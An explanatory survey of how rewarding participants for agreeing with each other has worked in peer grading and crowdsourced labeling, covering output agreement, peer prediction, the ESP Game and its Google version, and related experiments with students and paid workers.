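# Paying People to Agree: What Peer Grading and Crowdsourced Labeling Showed in Use

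## What it means to pay people for agreeing, and where it has been done

In peer grading, students mark one another's work. In crowdsourced labeling, a company or research group splits a large judging task, such as sorting offensive images from harmless ones, into small tasks that many people do online. Both replace one expert with several non-experts, and both leave the person in charge unsure whether the judgments are any good. Some operators therefore reward participants whose answers match those of other participants. An agreement reward is anything of value (points in a game, course credit, money, access to further work) that depends on such a match.

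Most operators would rather compare each answer with the ground truth, the correct label or grade as determined by a trusted check such as a staff grade or an automatic test, but this is often impractical. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that an operator who checked every worker on every task would be redoing the whole job. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, counted 13,972 submissions and 63,199 peer grades across two runs of a Stanford professor's human-computer interaction course on the online platform Coursera. Staff graded three to five submissions per assignment, at most 50 in all.

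Some questions have no ground truth. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, give the star rating of a product as an example. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, add cases in which the truth exists but the operator cannot use it. Only a product's owners know how often it breaks down, some outcomes arrive too late to motivate anyone, and a committee member with a veto can always make the outcome agree with her rating by rating the candidate badly.

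The reward also has to motivate effort. A grader has to read an essay before she has an opinion of it, whereas a customer who reviews a toaster already has one. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that a worker screening images can declare them all clean without looking at any. They credit David Evans, then at the course provider Udacity, with the related worry that a student may grade carefully in a qualifying exercise and stop trying once she qualifies.

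### The basic terms

In output agreement, the simplest agreement reward, two people see the same item and score if they give the same answer. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyzes a version in which a match earns 1 and a mismatch earns 0. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) presented the best-known case, the ESP Game, which gave two strangers points for typing the same word about an image. *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (Waggoner and Chen, 2014) widens the definition to cover near misses. For instance, two people might transcribe the same thirty seconds of speech and lose a little of the reward for each edit needed to turn one transcript into the other.

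A consensus grade is the single grade a system computes from several peer grades, for example their median. The operator rewards graders for agreeing only if it also scores them by how close they came to the consensus. A student in such a course then receives a grade on her own work, which depends on her classmates' reports, and credit for grading, which depends on her own reports. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, call this grading of the graders "meta-grading" and say most of the incentive problems arise there.

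Peer prediction is a family of scoring rules that reward honest reporting by using other people's reports, without ground truth. Miller and colleagues gave the name to a rule that scores a report by how well it predicts another person's report. Later writers used the name more broadly, and Frongillo and colleagues include output agreement in the family, though with weak guarantees.

The main weakness of paying people for agreeing is that it allows an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone gives answers unrelated to the item and nobody gains by being the only one to change. If all the other graders write "good" on everything, a grader who writes "bad" loses her point even when the work is bad.

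### A worked example

Suppose that 90% of items are good and 10% are bad. Each grader forms the right impression 80% of the time, whether the item is good or bad, and graders make their mistakes independently. The operator pays by output agreement.

Two honest graders who are each right 80% of the time match when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they match on 68% of items. Two graders who always say "good" match on every item, so they earn about 50% more than the honest pair without reading the work.

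Keeping graders apart to prevent collusion doesn't solve this problem, because a grader can do better by misreporting her impression even when she is sure that her peer is honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are bad, and each grader judges 80% of the good items and 80% of the bad ones correctly. Then 260 items look bad to her, of which 80 are bad and 180 are good. Her honest peer will say "good" on 144 of those 180 good items and 16 of the 80 bad ones, or 160 of the 260. So when an item looks bad to her, the chance that her peer says "good" is about 0.62, and she does better to report "good" too. When an item looks good to her, that chance is about 0.78, so reporting "good" pays better whatever she sees.

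The share of items on which she matches therefore depends on the two strategies as follows.

| Her strategy | Peer is honest | Peer always says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 68% | 74% |
| Always "good" | 74% | 100% |

Always saying "good" pays more in both columns. Nobody has to conspire. Each grader needs only to know that most items are good.

Honest grading would be an equilibrium if the graders were more accurate. After a "bad" impression, a grader should expect an honest peer to say "bad" only if the item is now more likely to be bad than good. With accuracy *q*, that requires 0.1 × *q* to exceed 0.9 × (1 − *q*), so *q* has to exceed 0.9. In general, when mistakes are equally likely in both directions, graders' accuracy has to exceed the share of items for which the most common answer is correct. At 95% accuracy, the chance that an honest peer says "good" after a grader's "bad" impression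 falls to about 0.34, so honesty is an equilibrium. Two graders would still earn more if both always said "good", because they would match on every item, while two honest graders at that accuracy match on 90.5%.

An operator who tracks only agreement and accuracy might not notice when graders stop answering honestly and label everything "good". Suppose 90% of items are good and honest graders are right 80% of the time. When they all switch to "good", agreement rises from 68% to 100%, and the share of correct labels rises from 80% to 90%. But the graders now catch none of the bad items, down from 80 in every 100, so the labels are worthless to anyone who collected them to find those items.

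The example assumes people who care only about the reward and know how common good items are. Real graders may be honest out of habit or pride, so the arithmetic shows the temptation but not how many people give in to it. De Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, saw some students give top marks to every submission in classes that used CrowdGrader, a tool that tied part of the credit to closeness to the consensus grade.

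### How far the problem reaches

Rewarding people for matching each other's reports can discourage honesty even when most items are not good. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are of high quality and please 85% of buyers, while the other half please 45%. A buyer who has had a bad experience should still expect the next buyer to be pleased with a probability of about 0.54, so a reward for matching would lead her to hide her bad experience. Miller and colleagues expect the same on eBay when a seller has a spotless record.

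Honesty requires that a person who has seen something think it the single most likely thing for others to have seen. Faltings and colleagues call this condition "self-dominating." People who count the customers in one restaurant at one moment meet it. The unhappy owner of a highly rated product may not, because she can reasonably conclude that she got a faulty unit. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) gives a looser requirement, that most of the crowd hold the correct answer, which can mislead. In the 90%/80% example, most graders form the right impression of every kind of item, but honesty still fails because a grader with a "bad" impression has good reason to suspect that she is wrong.

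Skill does not protect against this, and a skilled participant can be the first to abandon the truthful answer. Waggoner and Chen construct a case that can be illustrated with a specialist and a novice. Of every 100 items, 40 are type A and 60 are type B, and the two players must name the likelier type for each. The specialist can always tell. The novice recognizes 25 of the B items but cannot tell what the other 75 items are, so he would call those A, which is slightly likelier. When the specialist sees a B, she knows the novice will recognize it in only 25 cases out of 60 and will otherwise say A, so she says A. She therefore says A about every item, and the novice's best reply is to do the same, even when both know that the item is a B.

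The problem is worse when graders have a sense of how good an essay is, as they usually do, but must choose between two answers. Frongillo and colleagues model a grader's impression as a number, the essay's quality plus the grader's private noise, with an average of zero. Suppose the teacher asks for "high" whenever the impression exceeds 0.1. A grader at 0.11 ought to say "high". But because her impression is noisy and slightly above average, a peer's is likely to be a little closer to the average, and she should put the chance that it exceeds 0.1 at about 48%. She is then more likely to match the peer by saying "low". If the few graders nearest the line switch, the line moves to perhaps 0.13, which gives the next few a reason to switch, and so on until everyone says "low" about every essay. In this model, only a line exactly at the average can stay in place, and even then the slightest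 error starts it moving. These results come from equations, not observations of graders, but they suggest that grading in a course could start out honest and decay over a term without anyone planning it.

Waggoner and Chen prove that, under very weak conditions, every scheme that rewards unverified answers has an uninformative equilibrium, whatever its payment formula. Improved scoring rules can at best make that equilibrium pay less than honesty does. Output agreement has still stayed popular because it is easy to explain, works with almost any kind of answer, and doesn't require the operator to know anything about what participants believe.

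### What the deployments rewarded

Testing whether people behave as the arithmetic predicts requires evidence from systems that were actually used. That evidence is easy to misread because systems that look alike rewarded different things. The table lists some of the main systems. Three of its rows are based on the instructions that providers give to users: those of openSAP, the free course site of the software company SAP; Google's *Peer Review*, a help page for its Course Builder tool; and the support pages of the course platform edX.

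| Deployment | What people judged | What earned the reward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESP Game | Images | Points for typing the same word as a partner | von Ahn and Dabbish |
| CrowdGrader, university classes | Classmates' homework | Course credit for grades close to the consensus grade | de Alfaro and colleagues |
| Artificial intelligence course at EPFL, Switzerland | Quizzes | Extra course credit, for some graders under a peer-prediction rule | Burrell and Schoenebeck |
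| openSAP courses | The learner's own assignment | Bonus points for a self-evaluation within 10% of the peers' overall grade | openSAP |
| Human-computer interaction course on Coursera | Classmates' design work | Nothing for accuracy; the median peer grade became the author's grade | Piech and colleagues |
| Google Course Builder | Other learners' assignments | Only taking part: credit required a set number of reviews by a deadline | Google |
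| edX courses | Other learners' responses | Only taking part: the course team set a number of assessments to complete | edX |

The table omits paid annotation platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk because each customer sets the terms for the work they post, so no single row would be accurate for every customer.

The Coursera entry is slightly simplified. Students in that course also graded themselves, and they received the higher of their own grade and the median peer grade if the two were within five percentage points. A self-assessment close to the peers' grade could raise a student's grade, much as it did at openSAP, but grading classmates carefully could not. Piech and colleagues mention rewarding careful grading only as a side benefit of one of their proposed statistical models, in which a student's grade would depend slightly on how closely her grading matched that of others.

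The reward column matters most for the online courses, which supply much of the data on peer grading. Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013), in *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*, found that peer grades in the Coursera course correlated highly with staff grades. That is good evidence about how well students can judge design work, but it doesn't show that rewarding agreement produces honest grades. Students in the course didn't earn credit for matching other graders, so a student who thought a classmate's design was weak had no reason to consider what the others would write, as she would under an agreement reward.

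Bad results from these online courses also don't carry over to systems that reward agreement. Class Central's *The Problems of Peer Assessments at Scale* reports that some learners score submissions without looking at them, because they must score others before they can see their own result. A grader on CrowdGrader who gave everyone top marks produced the same data for a different reason. The online learner wants to finish, and a classmate who grades carefully loses only time. On CrowdGrader, careful graders also lost credit because their accurate grades disagreed with the inflated consensus, so each student who gave up on honest grading increased the loss for those who continued.

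## Choosing what participants must match: the ESP Game

An operator who rewards agreement has to decide what two people must agree on. In the ESP Game, they had to type the same word while looking at the same picture. Players produced over a million labels in four months this way, and most of the labels people checked fit their pictures. The rule also gave players a reason to type the most ordinary word they could think of, which led later designers to try other rules.

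### How the game worked

A central server started new games every 30 seconds and paired the waiting players at random. Partners couldn't communicate and didn't know each other's identity. Both saw the same image and typed guesses of up to 13 characters without seeing each other's. Their instructions were to think alike and type the same thing, not to describe the image. Since the image was all they had in common, words about it were the natural guesses.

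Once both players had typed the same word, they scored, the word became a label for the image, and the next image appeared. A pair had two and a half minutes for 15 images and earned a large bonus for finishing them all. The players could skip an image only if both pressed the pass button. If nobody else was online, a visitor played against guesses recorded from an earlier game.

Each label then became a taboo word for that image. The next pair shown the image saw the word on a list and could not type it, its singular or plural, or a phrase containing it. The list grew with each round, up to six displayed words, and the server retired an image when pairs kept passing on it. Von Ahn and Dabbish expected the first matches to be general words such as "man" or "picture" and meant the taboo words to push later pairs toward more specific labels.

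The operator could also require several pairs to agree on a word before accepting it. Requiring 40 pairs would make a label very reliable, but each label would take at least 40 rounds of play. The live version required only one pair to agree.

### What the first four months produced

The game opened on August 9, 2003. By December 10, 13,630 people had produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images, or about 93 labels per player and 4.3 per image. Players earned only points, which had no cash value, yet more than 80% of them played on more than one date, and 33 people played over 1,000 games each. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports at least 200,000 players and more than 50 million labels by July 2008.

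In one of three tests of label quality, von Ahn and Dabbish measured search precision. They drew ten labels at random from those attached to more than eight images and looked at the images that each label retrieved. The ten included "dog", "green" and "Witherspoon", for the actress Reese Witherspoon. Every image retrieved fit its label.

They then asked 15 people aged 20 to 25, who had not been playing the game, to type the six words that best described each of 20 images. For every image, these people as a group typed at least five of the game's six labels, and the three words they typed most often were all among the game's labels.

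Another 15 people rated the first six labels of 20 images. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six labels to describe the image to someone who couldn't see it. They thought 1.7% of the labels had nothing to do with the image.

These results are good, but the samples were small and favorable. Both sets of 20 images came from the first 1,023 images to collect more than five labels. Pairs had to match on an image at least six times before it entered that group, so images that confused players and made them pass were unlikely to be selected. Even among the easy images, 20 successes out of 20 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The test with describers was also lenient, because 15 people typed six words each for an image, and a label passed if it appeared once among those words, which could number up to 90.

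All three tests also checked only whether labels were correct, not whether they were specific, and a bigger sample would not have fixed this. "Man" is a correct label for any picture of a man, so it would have passed every test.

### Correct labels that add little information

Google ran its own version of the game, the Google Image Labeler, from 2006 to 2011 (Bodoff and Vaknin, *Don't Look Here*, 2013). In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009) used it to find out how much of the labeling required looking at the image. They wrote a program that played with human partners without processing the image, using only the list of taboo words and statistics on which words players had previously added to which lists.

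For each word *t* that it might type, the program estimated the chance that players would add it next to an image with the set of taboo words *T*:

P(*t* | *T*) ∝ P(*t*) × the product, over every *s* in *T*, of P(*s* already present | *t* added next)

The first factor is how common the word is overall. The other factors are high if the words already on the list usually come before *t*. For example, with "car" and "suv" on the list, the program typed "wheels", "vehicle" and then "truck", which matched.

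Over 205 games and 1,335 images, the program matched its partner on 69% of the images. It matched on 81% of the 1,105 images that had at least one taboo word, which implies a rate of only about 11% on the other 230, where it could only try words that are common across all images. So a person had to look at an image to provide its first label, but after that, word associations alone were usually enough to produce a match.

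The resulting labels may still have been right, because the program could match only on a word that its human partner had typed, and the partner could see the picture. Robertson and colleagues don't report how often two humans matched, so we can't tell whether the program did better or worse than an ordinary player. Their experiment does show that a match on an image with taboo words is weak evidence that both partners looked at the image.

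The labels were repetitive. In a set of about 14,500 images, players labeled 496 with "guy", and 81% of those also had the label "man". Of the 85 images labeled "clouds", 68% also had "sky". Colors made up more than 10% of all taboo words, and "black" alone accounted for 3.3% of all labels. Players tended to write "building" where they could have written "terraced house".

Robertson and colleagues measured the information in a label in bits, as −log₂ of the probability their model had assigned to it in advance. A label with a probability of 1 in 2 carries one bit, and a label with a probability of 1 in 1,024 carries ten. They calculated this for the labels images accumulated over many games and for the words a single player typed during one round.

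| Average bits, by position | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels an image accumulated | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Words one player typed in a round | 8.7 | 9.4 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.7 (5th and later) |

An image's later labels were easier to predict than its first, though the fifth still carried about four-fifths as much information. The program still matched so often because it typed about four words per image, its partner typed several too, and any overlap counted. Players began with obvious words and moved on to less obvious ones (second row), but the round ended at the first match. The program's matches were usually with its partner's second or third word, so the more informative words the partner might have typed later never reached the database.

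How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. In *Input-Agreement*, a paper about a music-labeling game, Law and von Ahn (2009) argue that overlapping tags help search because searchers also vary their words. A picture labeled both "guy" and "man" turns up for either query. But a search engine that already has millions of car pictures gains little from another labeled "car" and much more from one labeled "talbot 1923", an example from Robertson and colleagues.

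The operator must also decide when to stop collecting labels for an image. In *Playing GWAP With Strategies*, Chen, Wang and Chen (2009) derived a formula for the best number of rounds per image and tested it in simulations. The formula gives every additional label the same expected value. If later labels are worth less, as the first row of the table suggests, an operator who follows the formula will spend too many rounds on each image.

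### Paying more for unpredictable words

A natural remedy is to award more points for rarer words. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, point out that under the original rule, two players who matched on "painting" for a Picasso scored as much as two who recognized the painter. Google tried to correct this by awarding between 50 and 150 points, depending on how specific the word was.

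The correction was too weak to change a player's best strategy. Robertson and colleagues found that Google's points were only loosely related to how rare a word was. When their program played for the most points instead of the most matches, its first word was the same 95% of the time.

They proposed awarding points in proportion to the bits in the table, so that a word's score would depend on the words already attached to the image. "Red" would score low on a picture already labeled "sunset" and "sky", where it is easy to predict, and higher on one labeled "face" and "nose". They also proposed delaying matches on obvious words, so that "frigate bird" could match at once but "black" only after ten seconds. A third proposal was to hide the taboo words and give no points for matching on one, which would encourage players to start with less obvious words. They did not test any of these changes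 on players.

Bodoff and Vaknin tested hiding the taboo words, because they suspected that a visible list steers players toward similar words. They had 40 volunteers, mostly from a technology company and a technical high school, label 15 images. Half saw the taboo words throughout, while the other half learned that a word was taboo only if they typed it.

Players who saw the taboo list typed words closer in meaning to the taboo words than players who didn't. The average similarity was 0.21 against 0.18, on a measure that scores "dog" and "animal" at 0.76. The labels each image ended up with were also more alike, at 0.24 against 0.17. The first difference is small, and its statistical test treats 572 combinations of player and image as independent although they came from only 40 people. The direction of the difference is still consistent with the program's success, and both results suggest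 that a taboo list helps partners guess each other's next word. Bodoff and Vaknin acknowledge that players may have deliberately used the list as a hint about what their partner would type.

### Why players start with common words

Jain and Parkes show that a sensible player would type common words first under the game's original scoring. In their model, a fixed set of words fits each image, and everyone ranks these words in the same order from common to rare. A player first chooses how hard to think. With low effort she thinks of words only from the common end of the ranking, and with high effort she may think of any of them. She then chooses the order in which to type the words she has thought of. All matches earn the same points, but she prefers an early match because the game is timed.

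Suppose three words fit a picture: "tree", "green" and "oak". Each player thinks of two of them, and the chances of each word coming to mind first are 60%, 30% and 10% respectively. A player who has thought of "tree" and "oak" can work out that there is a 92% chance that her partner has also thought of "tree". If both type their more common word first, they have a 92% chance of matching immediately. If she starts with "oak" instead, they never match on the first word, because a partner who types common words first always leaves "oak" until second. They will match eventually either way, but starting with "oak" takes longer, and she has only 150 seconds for 15 images.

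Jain and Parkes prove more generally that when both players make a low effort and type common words first, neither can gain by changing alone. This holds for any word frequencies, provided the words are not all equally common. Low effort is also the best reply to a partner who thinks hard but still types common words first. The proof doesn't need to assume that thinking is tiring, because rare words are less likely to match even when they take no effort to think of.

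The model assumes that every word players consider fits the image, so it leaves out players who typed from an agreed word list, as some did on Google's version. It also assumes that players think of the same number of words and don't change their plans during a round. But its main prediction agrees with the second row of the table above, where players' first words were their most predictable.

The result reverses in the model if players care about matching on the rarest word possible and not about speed. Typing rare words first then becomes an equilibrium. In the example, the player who has thought of "tree" and "oak" would match on "oak" 29% of the time, up from 8%.

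Getting players to also make a high effort requires further conditions. Jain and Parkes prove that high effort is an equilibrium if word frequencies fall off roughly as they do in English, where the second most common word is about half as frequent as the first, and if points rise by a constant amount with each step to a rarer word. Points that at least double at each step also work. An operator would have to relax the time limit, because the result assumes that players don't care how soon they match. The operator would also have to set points before knowing which words fit an image. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding provisional points and adjusting them as more games reveal the relevant words.

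### Only what both players know

In that model, players differ only in which words come to mind. Waggoner and Chen consider players who know different things, and they find that output agreement, for any kind of question, elicits common knowledge. Something is common knowledge in their strict sense if both players know it whenever it is true, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If one player recognizes dachshunds and the other can only tell that the animal is a dog, then "dog" is common knowledge and "dachshund" is not.

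For any question, there is an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their common knowledge, and either would lose by deviating alone. In this equilibrium, a birdwatcher who sees a woodcock types "bird".

Waggoner and Chen also prove that no other payment rule can guarantee more specific answers without ground truth, unless the operator can assume something about how the participants' knowledge is related. The reason is that an expert's partners may learn nothing from the picture. Their answers then don't depend on it, so her expected payment for each possible answer doesn't either. If "woodcock" pays best when she sees a woodcock, it also pays best when she sees a snipe, so the payment gives her no reason to base her answer on what she sees.

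The type of answer also matters. Suppose players estimate a number, such as how many cells appear in a microscope image, and are penalized in proportion to the square of the difference between their estimates. A player might start from her honest estimate, work out her partner's best reply, then her own best reply to that, and so on. Waggoner and Chen show that this reasoning leads to the estimate that common knowledge supports. When players must instead name the most likely category, the same reasoning can lead both players to an answer they know is wrong, as it did for the specialist and the novice who called every item A. This gives operators some reason to ask for a number rather than a category when they can.

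These results assume that players start with the same beliefs about what they might be shown, know exactly which distinctions their partner can make, and carry this reasoning through to the end. Real players don't meet these assumptions, which can help the operator. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls output agreement a guessing game in disguise, but makes an exception for people who wrongly believe that most others share their view. A birdwatcher who overestimates how many people can recognize a woodcock will type "woodcock", and the word becomes a label if her partner happens to recognize it too.

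Common knowledge can also be quite specific. "Witherspoon" and "Alias", the title of a television series, were among the ten labels that von Ahn and Dabbish drew at random. They proposed using such knowledge in "theme rooms", where people who share an interest would label pictures on that subject. Art lovers could match on a painter's name, and students on the names of their professors. The version they evaluated had no such rooms.

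### Matching on something other than a word

The ESP Game's rule worked badly for sounds, which are harder to name than pictures. In *TagATune*, Law, von Ahn and colleagues (2007) tried it with 100 clips of about ten seconds each. In five days, 54 people signed up to play against recorded partners, and players chose to pass 36% of the time. At later demonstrations, Law and von Ahn saw players type "cars on a street" and "traffic" for the same sound and earn nothing. Players found they could match reliably only by typing something as vague as "music".

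The version of TagATune that opened in May 2008 replaced this rule with one called input agreement. Two players each hear a clip, and the clips may be the same or different. Each player types descriptions that the other can read, then decides whether the clips are the same. They score only if both are right. A vague tag such as "music" now hurts the player who types it, because it fits both clips even when they are different.

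In seven months, 14,224 people tagged 30,237 clips, and the share of rounds on which they passed fell to 0.5%. Both players answered correctly in 80% of completed rounds; two people guessing independently would both be right a quarter of the time. The new rule may not explain all of the drop in passing. In the prototype, players also had to give a particular kind of description, such as a color or a film genre, and Law and colleagues had blamed many of the passes on categories that made no sense for the sound. The released game dropped the categories and added music.

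Law and von Ahn still used agreement, but to filter the tags afterwards rather than to determine the reward. They counted a tag as verified if at least two players had independently entered it for the same clip, which left 108,558 of the 512,770 tags. They then asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about the tags for 20 clips, using almost the same questions that the ESP Game's raters had answered.

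| Tags or labels rated | Useful for describing the item | Nothing to do with the item |
|---|---|---|
| ESP Game, first six labels | 85% | 1.7% |
| TagATune, verified tags | 78% | 17% |
| TagATune, tags entered only once | 52% | 37% |

TagATune's tags look much worse by this measure, but many of the irrelevant ones were messages between partners. Players typed "same" 12,610 times and "diff" 11,046 times to announce their decisions, and Law and von Ahn left such words in the test although they are easy to remove. The gap between verified and unverified tags shows that agreement is still a useful check on quality when players aren't rewarded for it. Players still used general tags under the new rule, and the three most common tags were "classical", "guitar" and "piano".

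*ClueMeIn* (Harris, 2020) changed the task so that a general label would fail. Two players see the same three to nine similar pictures, such as sailboats, in different orders. One player is told which picture is the target and types a clue of up to three words, and the other tries to pick out that picture. "Boat" is useless as a clue because it describes every picture on the screen. The first player earns more for clues that few others have used for the target, and the second earns more for needing fewer guesses. Each also gets a bonus of 25% of their combined points, which discourages them from sabotaging each other.

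Harris compared ClueMeIn with a replica of the ESP Game on the same 473 pictures. Sixteen students produced 2,098 labels with the replica, and 24 students produced 4,514 with ClueMeIn. Ten other people then tried to identify pictures from their labels. With labels in random order, they were right 68.0% of the time for the replica and 88.7% for ClueMeIn. When they could also see how often players had used each label, they were right 78.1% and 96.6% of the time.

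Some of that advantage probably comes from ClueMeIn's pictures having more labels, 9.5 each compared with 4.4 for the replica's. The students had also played 886 games of ClueMeIn and only 373 of the replica, though Harris stopped each game by the same rule, when new labels became scarce. The test also favored ClueMeIn because both involved telling similar pictures apart. A label can help with that and still describe a picture poorly. The clues that separated one pair of nearly identical pictures were "rocks" and "grass", and Harris concedes that neither word describes much of the picture.

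## Stopping participants from matching without looking at the item

The dull words that ESP Game players typed at least fit the pictures. An operator has a bigger problem if players can match on a word unrelated to the picture. In 2004, von Ahn and Dabbish anticipated that a popular website might tell everyone to type "a" for every image. Any two players who followed this advice would match at once, and "a" would become a label.

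Their main defense was to keep such players apart. Players were paired at random, with a 30-second wait between starts, so friends who logged in together would not necessarily be paired. The server also never paired two players with the same internet address. If a plan spread anyway, pairs would match much faster, so the operator could watch for a sharp drop in the average time to a match. The operator could then pair many players with recordings of earlier players' guesses, which wouldn't include the agreed word, until the cheaters gave up.

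Von Ahn and Dabbish also suggested making each word that a pair matched on taboo for the rest of that pair's session, so that cheaters who typed "a" for every image could match on it only once. Cheaters could respond by typing "one" for the first image, "two" for the second and so on. But an image comes up at different points in different games, so cheaters would give it different numbers. An operator who required several pairs to agree on a label would then reject most of these numbers. The live game did not have this requirement.

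### Junk words in the Google Image Labeler

Google launched its version on August 31, 2006. The next day, netchicken1 (2006) quoted Google's instructions in *New Google image labeler*, a post on a forum for website owners. Players had 90 seconds with a random partner. Three days later, another member of the forum proposed that everyone play between 10:00 and 10:15 p.m. and type "snark pic" for every picture. A member who tried it found no partner doing the same, so random pairing was enough to stop this small group from coordinating.

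It did not stop a set of odd words from spreading later that month. Most of the first-hand evidence comes from players' comments on *Google Image Labeler Game*, a blog post by Google engineer Matt Cutts. On September 28, one player complained of partners typing "carcinoma", "accretion" and "bequeathing" for unrelated pictures. Others soon reported "diphosphonate", "congenita", "forbearance" and "googley". Players later listed "abrasives" and "entrepreneurialism" too, making nine words in all.

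Players could look at their partners' guesses after a game, so they learned the words from each other. One commenter, shown a picture of a Chinese stamp, pasted in seven of the words and matched on "bequeathing" with a partner who had also typed "yellow" and "stamp". Another commenter planned to paste "miscellany" into as many images as possible to see whether it would catch on.

The players could only guess who had started it. Some blamed spammers who wanted to attract searches on topics with expensive advertising. Others suspected Google's own automated partners, or a filter that replaced misspelled words. One thought the words gave players who couldn't communicate a way to match. That theory best explains why players would copy words they knew were junk, since the words could earn points.

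Random pairing is a weak defense against players who agree to enter the same rendezvous word for every image, because an extra guess takes so little time. Suppose an ordinary pair takes 10 seconds per image and so labels nine in a 90-second game. If one player pastes in the word first, adding a second per image, the pair still labels about eight. If both players use the word, each image might take two seconds, and the pair labels 45. A player who uses the word would then label more images on average once about 2% of players use it.

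An alarm based on average times could miss this. If 5% of players used the word, both players would use it in only one pair in 400. Those pairs would match very quickly, but the extra second would slow down many others, so the average would stay at about 10 seconds even though about one label in 80 would be junk. An operator would do better to look for individual pairs that match within two seconds on image after image. Google has not disclosed whether it ran either check.

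The episode gives less evidence about the other defenses. Experienced players reported that Google's game wouldn't accept the same word for two images in a row. This rule is weaker than a session-wide ban because players could alternate between two words, and one of Cutts's commenters noticed partners typing either "diphosphonate" or "accretion" for every image. Even a session-wide ban would have left players with nine words, enough for most of a game, since they boasted of labeling nine to twelve images in each. The ban would also have needed the stricter rule that several pairs must agree. Another commenter saw "diphosphonate" on the off-limits list of a picture it didn't fit, so if Google built its lists as the ESP Game did, the word had already become a label.

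If Google recorded games after the words had spread, recorded partners could even have made the problem worse by repeating those words to new players.

Players reported that Google had filtered out the nine words by early February 2007, that in March it removed some images that had become cues for them, and that the abuse stopped. A filter doesn't prevent players from using the same strategy with other words, but they would have had to spread a new list.

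By May, games lasted two minutes and Google was awarding extra points for specific words, but the bonus didn't depend on whether the label was right. Two players who both typed "Jupiter" for a picture of Saturn would presumably have scored as well as two who typed "Saturn". Extra points for rare words also increase the reward for players who match on a rare word without looking at the item, so an operator needs a way to catch junk labels before offering such a bonus.

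Google closed the game in September 2011 along with several other products, and its announcement, *A fall spring-clean* (2011), did not mention abuse. The University of Washington's *Collaborative Games* summarizes Nassim Jafarinaimi's study of what players and critics wrote online about the game. Jafarinaimi found five themes, including fun, helping a good cause, and playing to subvert and break the game. Neither the summary nor the blog comments give a count of junk labels, and players with a complaint were probably the most likely to comment. There is good evidence that the junk words spread and earned points, but not of how much damage they did.

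### Why small answer sets are easier to game

Players could type almost anything, and the ESP Game's spelling checker alone contained 73,000 words, so the junk words were useful only once many players knew them. Nobody has to publicize a plan when there are only two possible answers, because two strangers who each pick one and stick to it have an even chance of picking the same one.

In *Security Design in Human Computation Games*, Yu and Yan explain why the ESP Game's rules fail when the only labels are "cat" and "dog". Since any overlap in guesses counts, a player who types both labels always matches. Taboo words make the problem worse because the first label to become taboo is usually the correct one, which leaves only the wrong one. Fast matches would not be suspicious either, since an honest player can recognize a cat instantly.

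Yu and Yan designed a game in which two teams of two race to identify an animal. Each player gets one key press per image. The first team to agree wins coins, but if a team disagrees first, it loses them to its opponents, so guessing is risky.

In an earlier design, teammates who disagreed could guess again, and a light signaled when to do so. Yu and Yan realized the light would let strangers communicate. If a player pressed "cat" and the light signaled her to guess again, she knew her partner had pressed "dog". Two willing players could use this to settle on one key and press it for every image. Yu and Yan limited players to one guess per image, which made the light unnecessary, and removed it.

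The new rules make it harder to form such a plan, but two players who both happen to start with "cat" every time will still win. To address this, Yu and Yan also proposed trap images, whose labels the operator already knows. They didn't include these in a small pilot with volunteers, in which 1,585 of 1,613 labels were correct (98.3%). The pilot shows that people who want to play properly can label cats and dogs quickly and accurately, but it is a poor test of the defenses because the volunteers had little reason to cheat.

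### An experiment with money

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested whether people paid by peer prediction would settle on honest or uninformative answers. They recruited 1,988 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits a house that gives out M&M's and gummy bears. The share of M&M's is equally likely to be 20% or 70%. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, and pays each child according to what that child and the others say.

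In the versions that used peer prediction, groups of three or four players played together for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. Each player earned $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round. Gao and colleagues tried four payment rules and inferred players' strategies from the candies they received and the claims they made.

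| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all name the same candy | Games in which all settled on one candy | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match one other player; M&M's pay more | $0.91 | $1.50 (M&M's) or $1.20 (gummy bears) | About 46% on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Match one other player; both candies pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
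| Compare with three others; unanimous answers are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Not an equilibrium | None |
| Compare with three others; unanimous answers pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% on M&M's | None |

The second rule is output agreement with a small payment for a mismatch. Honesty was an equilibrium under this rule, unlike in the 90%/80% example, because a player with an M&M should estimate a 59% chance that another player also has one, and a player with a gummy bear should estimate a 66% chance that another player has a gummy bear. About a third of players began honestly. But nearly all of those who gave up on honesty switched to reporting "gummy bear", the more common candy overall, and some said in an exit survey that they had done so deliberately.

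The third and fourth rules removed the attraction of unanimous answers, but only 20% of players were honest throughout under the third rule, and 16% under the fourth. More than half of the players under the third rule used a strategy close to answering at random. Gao and colleagues suggest that these players may have been exploring a payment table too complicated to understand.

For comparison, other workers played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, whatever they said. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round.

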